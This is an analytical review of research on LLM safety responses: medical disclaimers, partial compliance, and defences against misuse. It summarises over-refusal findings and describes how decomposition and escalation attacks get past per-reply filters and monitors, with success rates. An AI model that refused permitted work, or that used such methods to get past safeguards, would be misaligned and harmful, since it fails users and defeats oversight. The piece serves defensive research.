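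About 97% of the answers included advice to consult a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse. About 2% had a disclaimer but no referral. The scale records only the strongest statement in each answer, so the study cannot show how many referrals came with a sentence like "I am not a doctor".

In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for disclaimers such as "please consult a professional doctor" in 300 answers about low back pain from ten models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They found such disclaimers in 221 of the answers (73.67%).

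| Study | What the researchers counted | How they reached the models | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models, medical questions | Statements that the model is not a medical professional or cannot give medical advice | Programming interface | 0.97% |
| Reis and colleagues | Those statements, and any advice to see a professional | Programming interface | 99% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Notices that the answer is for reference only or that the user should consult a doctor | Web browser | 73.67% |

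The effect of the definition is clearest for Grok 3, which appears in two of these studies. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers to medical questions. In the study by Reis and colleagues, 89% of its answers explicitly told the patient to see a professional, and fewer than 1% had neither a referral nor a disclaimer. Both teams used the programming interface, so the method of access cannot explain the difference. The questions may explain some of it, since unexplained symptoms give a model more reason to recommend a doctor than a general query does.

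The definition doesn't explain every high figure, though. Kamgaing Wappi, Cheng and colleagues (*Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, 2026) also looked for explicit statements that the model could not give formal medical advice or a diagnosis. Posing as worried parents, they showed chatbots 15 hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy and asked, for example, whether the child needed surgery. GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 76.8% and Claude 3.5 in 60.0%. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4o's disclaimer rate for mammograms was never above 11.7%.

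Several differences between the studies may explain this. Kamgaing Wappi and colleagues used ordinary chat sessions, which may include instructions that the programming interface lacks. Their questions concerned a particular child and often asked for a recommendation. They also seem to have counted slightly more statements as disclaimers, since one of their typical examples is a statement by GPT-4o that it can't diagnose or recommend surgery from an image alone. Sharma and colleagues' example search phrases might not have matched that sentence. A claim that disclaimers have vanished, or that nearly every answer has one, therefore means little without the definition of a disclaimer, the questions asked and the product tested.

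### When a disclaimer carries information

Even an accurate count of disclaimers does not show whether they help readers tell good answers from bad ones. They can do so only if they appear more often on answers that are riskier or less reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives 1,000 medical answers and 100 of them contain a dangerous mistake. If all 1,000 carry the same disclaimer, it does not help readers identify those 100.

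| Where the model puts disclaimers | Dangerous share of answers with a disclaimer | Dangerous share of answers without one |
|---|---|---|
| On 990 answers, including all 100 dangerous ones | 10.1% | 0% |
| On 10 answers, all of them dangerous | 100% | 9.1% |
| On 150 answers, including 80 dangerous ones | 53% | 2.4% |

If the model puts disclaimers on nearly everything, a reader who sees one learns almost nothing, because one answer in ten is dangerous overall. If it uses them very rarely, a disclaimer can be a reliable sign of danger, but 90 of the 100 dangerous answers have none. In the last row, the reader has good reason to check the answers with a disclaimer and can be fairly comfortable with the rest.

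Bayes' rule gives the general relation. Here *D* means that the answer has a disclaimer:

odds of danger after seeing D = odds of danger before × P(D | dangerous) / P(D | safe)

In the last row, 80% of the dangerous answers have a disclaimer, compared with about 7.8% of the safe ones. The ratio is about 10, so a disclaimer multiplies the odds that an answer is dangerous by about ten. In the first row the ratio is only 1.01. If every medical answer had a disclaimer, as Sharma and colleagues propose, the ratio would be exactly 1. Readers could then use only the disclaimer's wording to distinguish dangerous answers from safe ones, so the part of the proposal that varies the wording matters more than the part that makes disclaimers compulsory. A constant disclaimer could still remind readers that no doctor had checked the answer, but only experiments on readers can show whether such reminders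 change what people do.

### Whether disclaimers follow the seriousness of the case

In the image tests by Sharma and colleagues, models gave disclaimers significantly more often for high-risk images, such as suspicious mammograms, malignant skin lesions and X-rays showing pneumonia. GPT-4 Turbo gave a disclaimer for 34% of all mammograms but for 52% of those in the most suspicious category.

The pattern was different for answers to written questions. Across all the models, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% about mental health, but only 4.8% about emergencies and 2.5% about medication. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of its mental health answers and 0.3% of its medication answers. A wrong answer about a drug interaction can do serious harm, so these disclaimers seem to reflect how sensitive a subject feels more than how dangerous a mistake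 would be.

Referrals did better in the study by Reis and colleagues. A doctor and a psychologist first sorted the patients' messages into low, intermediate and high urgency. All four models gave stronger referrals to the more urgent cases. Of the 213 answers that told the patient to seek help urgently, only 15 (7%) went to low-urgency cases, although such cases made up 34% of the messages. Of the 135 answers that did not plainly tell the patient to see a professional, four concerned a high-urgency case.

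A patient can therefore learn something from the strength of a referral, even though nearly every answer contains one. The models were less discriminating about minor complaints. GPT-4o, for example, plainly told most low-urgency patients to see a professional, although the raters thought online advice would be enough at first. Reis and colleagues warn that such caution could burden health services. The study also did not check whether the advice was correct. A strong referral can indicate that symptoms may be serious, but not whether the rest of the answer is right.

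### Whether disclaimers follow the model's mistakes

Sharma and colleagues found that models that diagnosed medical images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. The correlation was −0.64, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. It was stronger for mammograms, at −0.70, and not statistically significant for chest X-rays or skin images. They regard the pattern as a safety concern because patients may place too much trust in an accurate model. A critic of disclaimers could see it as good news, because the models that most needed disclaimers tended to give them most often.

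Neither reading shows that a disclaimer helps someone judge a particular answer. The correlation compares whole models, but a patient usually uses only one and needs to know whether it gives more disclaimers when it is wrong. Newer models also tend to be more accurate, so the correlation could simply reflect developers improving diagnosis and cutting disclaimers over the same years. The correlation is also weak for written questions, at about −0.12 between a model's accuracy score and its disclaimer rate in the figures that Zhang and colleagues published.

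Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, came closer to the right comparison by checking whether the eye problems that produced more harmful answers also produced more disclaimers. They wrote ten short descriptions of eye problems and gave each one to both models five times. ChatGPT-4o included a disclaimer in 41% of its answers and DeepSeek R1 in 58%. The researchers, who are ophthalmologists, judged 50% of ChatGPT-4o's answers and 38% of DeepSeek R1's to be potentially harmful.

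| Eye problem | ChatGPT-4o: disclaimers | ChatGPT-4o: harmful answers | DeepSeek R1: disclaimers | DeepSeek R1: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry eye | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Scratched cornea | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sudden double vision | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Across all ten problems, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers had almost no relationship with harm. ChatGPT-4o's disclaimers tended weakly to appear where there was less harm, so a reader who took a missing disclaimer as a sign of safety would have done slightly worse than one who ignored disclaimers. These results show that a model can give many disclaimers without putting them where its advice is harmful, but ten problems and two models are too few to prove that disclaimers are generally misleading.

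Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between written questions and scans. On 25 written questions, 88.4% of the models' recommendations were accurate and 82.8% of the answers had a disclaimer. On five difficult cases with scans, the models often missed the main problem, and only 28% of the answers had a disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included one in every written answer but in none of its answers about scans. The researchers chose the five cases to expose weaknesses, so the models would probably do better on ordinary scans. They suggest, but did not test, that developers trained the models to be cautious mostly on text, so a word such as "tumour" prompts a disclaimer but a picture of one may not. They want developers to train models until an image of a bone triggers the same safeguards as a written request to diagnose it. That would add disclaimers where these models were least reliable,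 but patients with scans would still not know which answers were wrong.

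## The case that partial answers help attackers

Someone who means harm looks for anything usable in a chatbot's reply, and critics have three worries about giving that person a response between refusal and full help. A warning attached to a dangerous answer leaves all the dangerous information in place. After a general answer, the person can ask for slightly more. And several answers that are each safe may add up to something dangerous.

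### Dangerous answers with a warning on top

*RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to biological research prompts, shows that the label "partial compliance" can cover very different responses. Nine models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly assisted with 10% or more of them. Their partial responses ranged from a "full synthesis protocol with a disclaimer" to redirecting the user to harmless information on a related subject. The disclaimer doesn't make the protocol any less usable, so that response is a full answer with a warning.

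A developer who tracks only refusals, or who treats every expression of concern as caution, would miss this difference. This is a strong objection to relying on warnings when some askers mean harm, but it does not apply to an answer that really leaves out the dangerous part.

### Asking for slightly more

In gradual escalation, an attacker starts with a harmless question and asks for a little more in each message, often building on the model's previous reply. A general answer can help by supplying terms for the next question. For example, a burglar who learns the name of a method can then ask about it directly, but a hard refusal would not have given him the name.

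*Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a paper on defences, cites 2024 tests in which people who attacked over several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time. Single-message attacks on the same defences succeeded less than 10% of the time. More recent models may resist these attacks better.

Another defence, *THRD* (2026), treats a partly helpful reply as an early sign that the conversation is moving towards harm, even though one such reply rarely breaks the rules outright. THRD therefore assesses each reply after the model sends it and uses the result when it judges the next turn.

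Attackers who ask for more detail with each request should fail if the model holds every reply to the same limit, because the fifth request then gets no more than the first. Safe-completion training should help the model hold that limit, but its reward can favour a more helpful answer with a minor violation over a less helpful one with none, and a series of minor violations may give an attacker everything they need.

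Escalation also has to end in an answer that breaks the rules. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that a filter on the model's output has a good chance of catching that answer. If someone combines harmless answers instead, there is no rule-breaking answer for the filter to catch.

### How safe answers add up

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to force the model to produce a forbidden reply, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants the forbidden knowledge, and can work it out from replies to permitted questions alone.

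A party game shows how this is possible. A host hides a prize in one of 16 boxes, each with a different combination of colour (red or blue), size (large or small), shape (round or square) and material (wood or tin). The host refuses to say which box holds the prize but will answer questions about its individual features. Each answer halves the number of possible boxes. A player who asks about all four features can identify the box, although the host never named it.

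To measure what such a player has learned, Glukhov and colleagues define impermissible information leakage. It compares the probability that the adversary gives to the correct forbidden answer before and after the exchange:

leakage = p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

The logarithm reflects how many times more confident the adversary has become. Multiplying by the final probability gives more weight to cases where the adversary ends up nearly sure. For example, a rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first counts as 100 times as much leakage. The measure excludes growing confidence in permitted conclusions, since the developer has no reason to prevent that.

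The table applies the formula to the game, with logarithms to base 2.

| Answers received | Boxes that still fit | Probability of the right box | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the host allows any answer that leaks no more than 0.2, and checks each one as if the player knew nothing yet. Each of the four answers leaks 0.125 by this measure and passes, but together they leak 4, 32 times the amount measured for a single answer. The check fails because how much an answer leaks depends on what the player already knows. The colour of the box leaks 0.125 to a player who knows nothing, but 1 to a player who has narrowed the choice to two boxes of different colours.

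Glukhov and colleagues therefore set the limit by the worst case. If no single answer can leak more than ε, even to an adversary who already knows a good deal, then the leakage from *k* answers is at most:

kε + a term for dependence between the answers

They argue that the extra term disappears when all the replies follow from a single true fact, as in the game. In the game, ε is 1 and *k* is 4, so the limit is 4, exactly the amount the player learned. The limit rises with every question, so capping each answer puts a fixed cap on the total only if the developer also limits the number of questions.

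### The parallel with privacy, and the cost of a guarantee

Privacy researchers faced a similar problem earlier. Organisations used to rely on deleting names from a dataset before releasing it, but someone with outside information could sometimes still identify the people in it, because a combination of ordinary details may fit only one person. Differential privacy instead limits how much a release can reveal about any individual, usually by adding controlled random noise. Glukhov and colleagues want AI safety to make the same change, from checking each output to limiting what someone can infer from all of them together.

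The comparison is imperfect because a statistician usually wants an average, which a little noise barely affects, while someone asking a dual-use question may want the very fact the developer wants to withhold.

Glukhov and colleagues show the cost with a defence adapted from survey methods. The model gives its real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply:

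t = ε / largest possible leakage from one answer

If this comes to more than 1, the model always answers. To keep the total leakage in the game to 1 over four questions, the host needs an ε of 0.25. The largest possible leakage from one answer is 1, so the host can answer only a quarter of the time, and an honest player gets a quarter of the usual help. The guarantee is also stricter than this game requires, since a player who asked each question once would learn about 0.24 on average, compared with the limit of 1.

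They also prove that every defence with such a guarantee limits what honest users can learn. The loss may be small for someone whose question only resembles a dangerous one, but it is large for someone who needs the forbidden fact itself, such as a vaccine researcher, because the defence cannot give the researcher that fact while keeping it from an attacker.

### How much decomposition helped in tests

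Glukhov and colleagues also tried decomposition on multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. A small attacking model sent related questions to a larger one, typically in about six exchanges, and used the replies to choose an answer. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, information leakage per biology question was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for PAIR, an automated jailbreak. Decomposition also triggered the filter less than a third as often as PAIR.

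These tests did not show whether the attacker needed a powerful model at all. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a harder test to find out. They defined uplift as follows:

uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of a weak model alone

To measure this and test safeguards, a benchmark needs questions that weak models fail and safe models refuse. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidate questions. They kept those that Claude refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and on which several strong, compliant models agreed. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity. A weak model without safeguards then split each biology question into parts, sent these to a strong model and combined the replies.

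| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct after the best jailbreak | Correct after improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

The weak model alone did about as well as guessing. Decomposition had the clearest advantage on GPT-5, which resisted the other attacks best. With the ordinary version of the method, GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the parts but only about 1% of the original questions. When a model was willing to answer a question directly, splitting it up made the results worse. This suggests that decomposition helped by getting around refusals, not by being a better way to solve problems.

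The questions are a better test of uplift than earlier ones, but there are only 50, and answering a multiple-choice biology question is much easier than carrying out an attack. The models tested are also more than a year old.

### Whether the restricted answer is to blame

Defenders of middle responses can reply that decomposition works just as well on a model that only refuses or complies. The attacker chooses parts that look harmless, and such a model answers them in full. In the party game, the player found the box even though the host refused outright to answer the only forbidden question.

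The benchmark results offer some support for this reply, since the attack succeeded more often with the refusal-trained o3 than with GPT-5. The two models differ in too many ways for this to show that safe completion helps against decomposition, but there is no sign that partial answers made GPT-5 easier to attack than o3.

The relevant quantity is the additional uplift from the restricted answers themselves:

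extra uplift = success rate when the model restricts its answers − success rate when it refuses the same requests

Suppose a harmful task has ten parts, and eight of them look harmless. A model that refuses risky requests and a model that gives only general answers to them would both answer those eight parts in full. They differ only on the two parts that look risky, where the attacker gets general answers from the second model and nothing from the first. The extra uplift is close to zero if those answers repeat what is in any textbook, but an answer that names the approach the attacker was missing could turn a failed attempt into a successful one. The attacker could also escalate by using that name in another harmless-looking question.

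No study seems to have isolated the extra uplift that partial compliance gives attackers. *RefusalBench* describes the uplift from partial compliance as still uncharacterised. Yuan and colleagues built a matched pair of experimental models that would be well suited to measuring it, but they compared the two only on single replies. Measuring the extra uplift would require giving the same attacker access to each model in turn, with the same tasks and number of questions, and comparing how often the attacker succeeded.

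Until someone does this, the evidence gives reason for concern about judging each reply alone, whichever policy the model follows, but it does not show that replacing restricted answers with refusals would prevent much decomposition.

### Defences that look across requests

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested whether a defender could detect decomposition. They report the results as AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard, an open safety filter that judged one prompt at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on decomposed questions. Training it on examples of the attack raised its score on decomposed questions to 0.76.

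They then tried a defence that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and judges them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model, Llama 3 70B, as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller trained filter. False alarms still increased considerably when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's requests.

Later work has improved on this by changing what the defender records. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, record which components of a known type of attack each session has produced, and combine these records for each user. Duplicate or harmless sessions add nothing to the record, and a component stays on it once found. Like safe completion, the method is based on what the model has supplied and ignores the user's stated reasons. When a detector judged each session separately, 96.2% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only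 44.6% of attacks, compared with 75.0% for Magnet. Magnet can recognise only attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and it assumes that each attacker uses only one account.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, allow for attackers who use more than one account. Their monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for a standard monitor with the same false alarm rate. When the ratio was ten to one, it caught 81% to 87%. The review added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

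At the 65.8% setting, the monitor wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations. A service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt about 14,700 of them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues write that their monitor helps catch distributed misuse but does not solve the problem.

A monitor also has to raise the alarm at the right time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. The monitors they designed to judge the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition. Pramod and colleagues then counted an alarm as correct only if it came after the agent's first harmful commitment and no later than when the task was completed. Every monitor did poorly on decomposition by this standard. A late alarm cannot undo the harm, and an early one, much like over-refusal,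 interrupts a conversation in which nothing harmful has happened yet.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a service can neither link an attacker's requests nor limit retries, it cannot reliably stop decomposition attacks by monitoring requests alone without also blocking many honest requests.

### Graded access

Developers have begun to combine limits on answers with checks on who is asking, mostly in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone fixing the code or planning to attack it. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI moved in April away from restricting what its models do and towards verifying who gets access to sensitive capabilities.

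OpenAI now runs this programme under the name Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels, which it introduced in October 2026.

| Level of access | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |
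| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test their security |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

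For a verified professional, fuller answers remove many of the drawbacks of restriction that Glukhov and colleagues describe. Verification also lets the developer link a history of requests to a known identity. In return, applicants must complete paperwork and give up some privacy. Individuals who apply to either company must verify their identity, and Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data. Some limits remain after approval. For example, Anthropic forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data at all three levels.

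OpenAI also tells users that additional safety checks may depend on recent activity on their account as well as on the request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, for its specialised cyber models the company may temporarily cut off access when suspicious activity in a customer's traffic passes a threshold. If the customer gives each of its users an identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access.

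Anthropic also passes some flagged requests to a less capable model. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, riskier cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 may go to the older Opus 4.8. Dual-use questions to Opus 5.5 in fields such as virology and toxicology go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice and a label on the reply. Anthropic at first made such downgrades without telling users and began disclosing them after criticism, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026).

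This measure limits uplift differently from a restricted answer, because the older model may answer in full but is less able to help an attacker. The benefit depends on the gap in capability between the two models, and shrinks if the older one can already do the dangerous part. The measure may also slow escalation, because the rest of the conversation stays with the older model unless the user switches back. Anthropic warns that switching back may trigger the same safeguards again if the flagged request is still in the conversation.

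## Does a general answer leave out what is dangerous?

When Uppaal and colleagues sorted replies by type in OpenSafeIntent, general answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. This goes against developers' expectation that a general answer to a dual-use question will be safe because it leaves out the steps. OpenAI's results cannot confirm that expectation, because the 9-point gain in safety that Yuan and colleagues report for dual-use prompts covers all types of reply together.

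### One task with three intentions

Many safety tests use unrelated harmless and harmful prompts. The harmful ones may also be more technical or cover other subjects, so a model that treats them differently may not be responding to intent. OpenSafeIntent avoids this by keeping the level of detail within each set about the same and varying only the intent. A set about locks might have one question from a trainee locksmith, a dual-use question that gives no reason, and one from someone who wants to get into a neighbour's flat. Each set also includes four rewordings of the dual-use question, which makes seven prompts per set and 805 across the 115 sets.

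GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. The prompts cover seven kinds of harm, including fraud, dangerous substances and misuse of private data, and six kinds of task, such as explanation, planning and troubleshooting. Four computer science students then reviewed the sets and, on average, accepted 97.8% of the dual-use prompts as having both plausible honest and plausible harmful uses.

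Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models, including the two that had created the prompts. Two automated graders, both based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 4 and its harm from 0 to 3. The researchers then converted helpfulness to a 0-to-1 scale and harm to either safe (1) or unsafe (0).

### Why average safety can mislead

Mean safety is the share of all answers that are safe. Triplet safety is the share of sets in which the model answers all three main prompts safely:

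mean safety = safe answers / all answers

triplet safety = sets with three safe answers / all sets

Two models can have the same mean safety and very different triplet safety. In this invented example, each model answers three sets of three prompts.

| Set | Model A: benign, dual-use, malicious | Model B: benign, dual-use, malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe, safe, safe | safe, unsafe, safe |
| 2 | safe, safe, safe | safe, unsafe, safe |
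| 3 | unsafe, unsafe, unsafe | safe, safe, unsafe |
| Mean safety | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Triplet safety | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Model A fails on one task, while Model B can fail on any of them. If a model's mean safety is 90%, its triplet safety can range from 70%, when every failure is in a different set, to 90%, when all three responses in a set fail together. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety, so its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks.

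A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both measures. Uppaal and colleagues therefore also measure safety-gated helpfulness, which multiplies the safety score by the helpfulness score. This is similar to OpenAI's training reward, but here the safety score can only be 0 or 1, so an unsafe answer scores 0 however helpful it is. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average of 0.56 over all three intentions, and the average model scored 0.42.

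On dual-use prompts alone, models scored 0.48 on average. Most of the points they lost were for unsafe answers, and few were for being too cautious. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a task safely, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower. These tasks may be easier than the rest, but the small gap suggests that a safe answer to an ambiguous question need not be much less useful than an answer to a benign one.

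### How often each type of answer was unsafe

Uppaal and colleagues divided the answers to the dual-use prompts into refusals, general answers on the requested topic, reframed answers and direct answers. Refusals were too rare to analyse. The first two columns of figures below are the study's averages across the models. The last two are products of those averages, so they are estimates.

| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Share of this type that was unsafe | Unsafe answers per 1,000 answers | Share of all unsafe answers |
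|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 22.01% | 58.14% | 128 | 37% |
| Direct | 21.60% | 52.06% | 112 | 33% |
| Reframed | 54.18% | 18.65% | 101 | 30% |

General answers made up little more than a fifth of the total but over a third of the unsafe output. Reframed answers were much safer individually, but they were so common that they still made up nearly a third of the unsafe output.

The six-point gap between general and direct answers is too small to show that general answers are more dangerous. The models also probably gave direct answers to the requests that seemed least risky. The percentages don't measure how severe the unsafe answers were, because a general answer with one useful hint counts the same as a complete procedure. OpenAI's claim that safe-completion models "fail softer" could therefore still be true. However, the figures contradict the assumption that an answer without steps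 is normally safe.

### How an answer without steps can still help

Leaving the steps out of an answer protects people only from someone who needs those steps. A burglar who can already force a window may want to know which houses to choose, and he could learn that from a general account of how burglars recognise an empty house. Uppaal and colleagues argue that an abstract answer can keep the question's risky aim and reveal useful mechanisms, weak points or strategies.

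Their results by type of task fit this explanation. Models were most consistently safe when users asked for a plan or procedure, where the danger is easy to see. They did considerably worse on explanation and troubleshooting. Someone whose attempt keeps failing may only need to know why, and one sentence can explain that without giving any instructions.

A general answer may therefore help experts more than beginners. A trained chemist who learns which of several approaches works can supply the steps, while a beginner given the same answer still has nearly everything to learn. Withholding detail is a better defence against beginners than against experts, who may be more dangerous.

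Other benchmarks make it easier for a general answer to pass. In *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer people looking for information, an answer gets full marks for dual-use safety if it stays at a "conceptual, analytical, or defensive level". An answer fails if it leaves someone who intends harm measurably closer to their goal, for example by naming a method precisely enough to narrow the search. A general answer can meet both descriptions, and the grader must then decide which matters more. Adding a perfunctory caveat such as "use responsibly" does not stop an answer from failing.

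### Whether reframing makes the answer safer

Uppaal and colleagues recommend reframing over abstraction. There is good reason to expect reframing to work, because a reframed answer addresses a different task. But the models determined which requests got a reframed answer, and those may have been the easier ones.

Suppose 10% of answers to easy requests and 70% of answers to hard ones are unsafe, whatever type of answer the model gives. Reframing would then have no effect on safety.

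| Type of answer | Easy requests | Hard requests | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reframed answers | 86 | 14 | 18.4 |
| 100 general answers | 20 | 80 | 58 |

These totals almost match the real ones, even though only the mix of requests differs. The real mix is unlikely to be this lopsided, but it could easily explain some of the gap. The models may also explain some of it, if those that reframe most often are also more careful in general. The definition of a reframed answer contributes too, because an answer counts as reframed only if the new task is safer than the original.

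A better test would instruct the same model to answer every prompt twice, once in general terms and once by reframing the task. If reframing still did far better, developers would have strong reason to train models to prefer it. They would still need to check that the new task was of some use to the user.

### The same request in different words

A limit on detail does little if users can get past it by rephrasing. Uppaal and colleagues gave each model five wordings of every dual-use prompt. On average, all five answers were safe for 53.24% of the prompts, all five were unsafe for 21.39%, and the answers were mixed for the other 25.37%.

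Someone who tried all five wordings would therefore get at least one unsafe answer for 46.76% of the tasks, compared with about 34% for a single attempt, going by the estimates above. Repeated attempts raise the risk, but less than they would if each wording carried an independent 34% risk, in which case only about 12% of the sets would have been safe throughout. Much of the risk evidently depends on the task and the model, and rewording changes whether the answer is safe in about a quarter of cases.

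Randomness, rather than wording, may explain some of those cases. Most of the models ran at their default settings, which usually include some randomness, so sending the same prompt five times might also have produced a mixed set. The cause hardly matters to an attacker, who can resend a prompt as easily as rephrase it, but a developer who mistakes randomness for an effect of wording might train a model on thousands of paraphrases and leave the randomness untouched.

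Honest users also get uneven help. The gap between a model's best and worst safety-gated helpfulness across the five wordings averaged 0.29, or 0.15 when Uppaal and colleagues counted only safe answers. For GPT-5.4 the gap fell from 0.27 to 0.08, so its safe answers were about equally useful and most of the variation came from answers that crossed the safety limit. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell only from 0.32 to 0.23, so two people who phrased the same honest question differently could get safe answers from Claude that were noticeably different in usefulness.

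### Failing to see a risk and failing to act on it

A model may give an unsafe answer because it fails to detect that the request calls for caution, or because it detects this and includes the dangerous detail anyway. To separate the two causes, Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and showed them to that model again without its answer. They asked it whether the right response was an unrestricted answer, a constrained answer or a refusal. They counted the original mistake as a detection failure if the model chose an unrestricted answer, and as an execution failure if it chose either of the others.

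Both kinds of failure were common, and the balance between them varied widely, even among models with similar rates of unsafe answers. GPT-5.4 tended towards execution failures. It often recognised that it should restrict its answer or refuse, yet it had given unsafe detail when it answered normally. Uppaal and colleagues consider this consistent with its safe-completion training. The reward in that training can allow minor violations, which could contribute to the problem, but nobody has tested this.

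The test probably overstates how much risk the models had detected when they first responded. Asking a model which response is appropriate hints that there may be a risk, and an ordinary user's request doesn't include that hint. Some of the execution failures may be cases where the model could have detected the risk but did not.

The remedy still depends on this distinction. A model that cannot identify why a request is risky needs better training on that kind of risk, while one that can do so when asked might do better if it checked its draft against the limit before replying.

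### How far to trust the grades

All of these results depend on an automated grader's judgement of what is dangerous. To check it, the four students scored 120 answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The grader's scores were close to theirs on benign and malicious prompts. On dual-use prompts, it rated harm an average of 0.71 points lower than they did on the scale from 0 to 3, so the true share of unsafe answers may be higher than reported. The true gap between types of answer could be larger or smaller than reported. For example, it would be smaller if the grader missed more harm in reframed answers than in general ones.

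The students' judgments are not definitive either, because deciding whether a hint would help someone make a poison takes expertise that computer science students are unlikely to have. The prompts are synthetic and may not resemble what people type. Each test ended after one reply. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4, are now several releases old.

Automated graders generally have difficulty judging what remains in a restricted answer. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, studied biology assistants with an added safeguard that could allow a drafted answer, attach a warning, remove parts of it or refuse. The safeguard's label does not show what the user can still learn, so Mahato tried to find an AI grader that could. The tests included adding or deleting operational content to check that the score moved in the right direction, and reformatting an answer to check that the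 score stayed the same. None of the three families of grader passed when they scored several qualities together. Mahato therefore does not claim that the safeguard removed dangerous content.

In a follow-up with 8,640 judgements, the graders detected the edits more accurately when they judged one quality at a time and chose from a few ordered levels. Uppaal and colleagues used that format, which gives some reason to trust their results, though an edited template is easier to judge than a natural answer.

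### Other tests of partial answers

In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on health questions. They started with 2,306 harmful prompts and had another model rewrite them as harmless ones that a chatbot might still refuse. Seven safety filters then screened the rewritten prompts, and the researchers kept the 31,920 that at least four classified as harmless.

Their safe completion rate is the share of prompts that, according to the model Grok 4, received a partial or full answer. They describe such an answer as one that also acknowledges the risks, but the formula counts only how fully the model answered. A model can therefore score well by answering everything in full. Alibaba's Qwen-Max did best of the five models they plotted, with a rate of about 70% on the hardest 1,000 prompts and almost no refusals. Refusing so rarely may be right if the prompts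 are harmless, but the result does not show that Qwen-Max can tell which part of an answer to withhold.

Some of the prompts are also less innocent than labelled. One asks for a way to alter the colours in skin images so that they support an "illusory" story about moles, which sounds like a request to fake medical evidence. Fifteen models refused it, and the benchmark penalised them even though refusing may have been correct.

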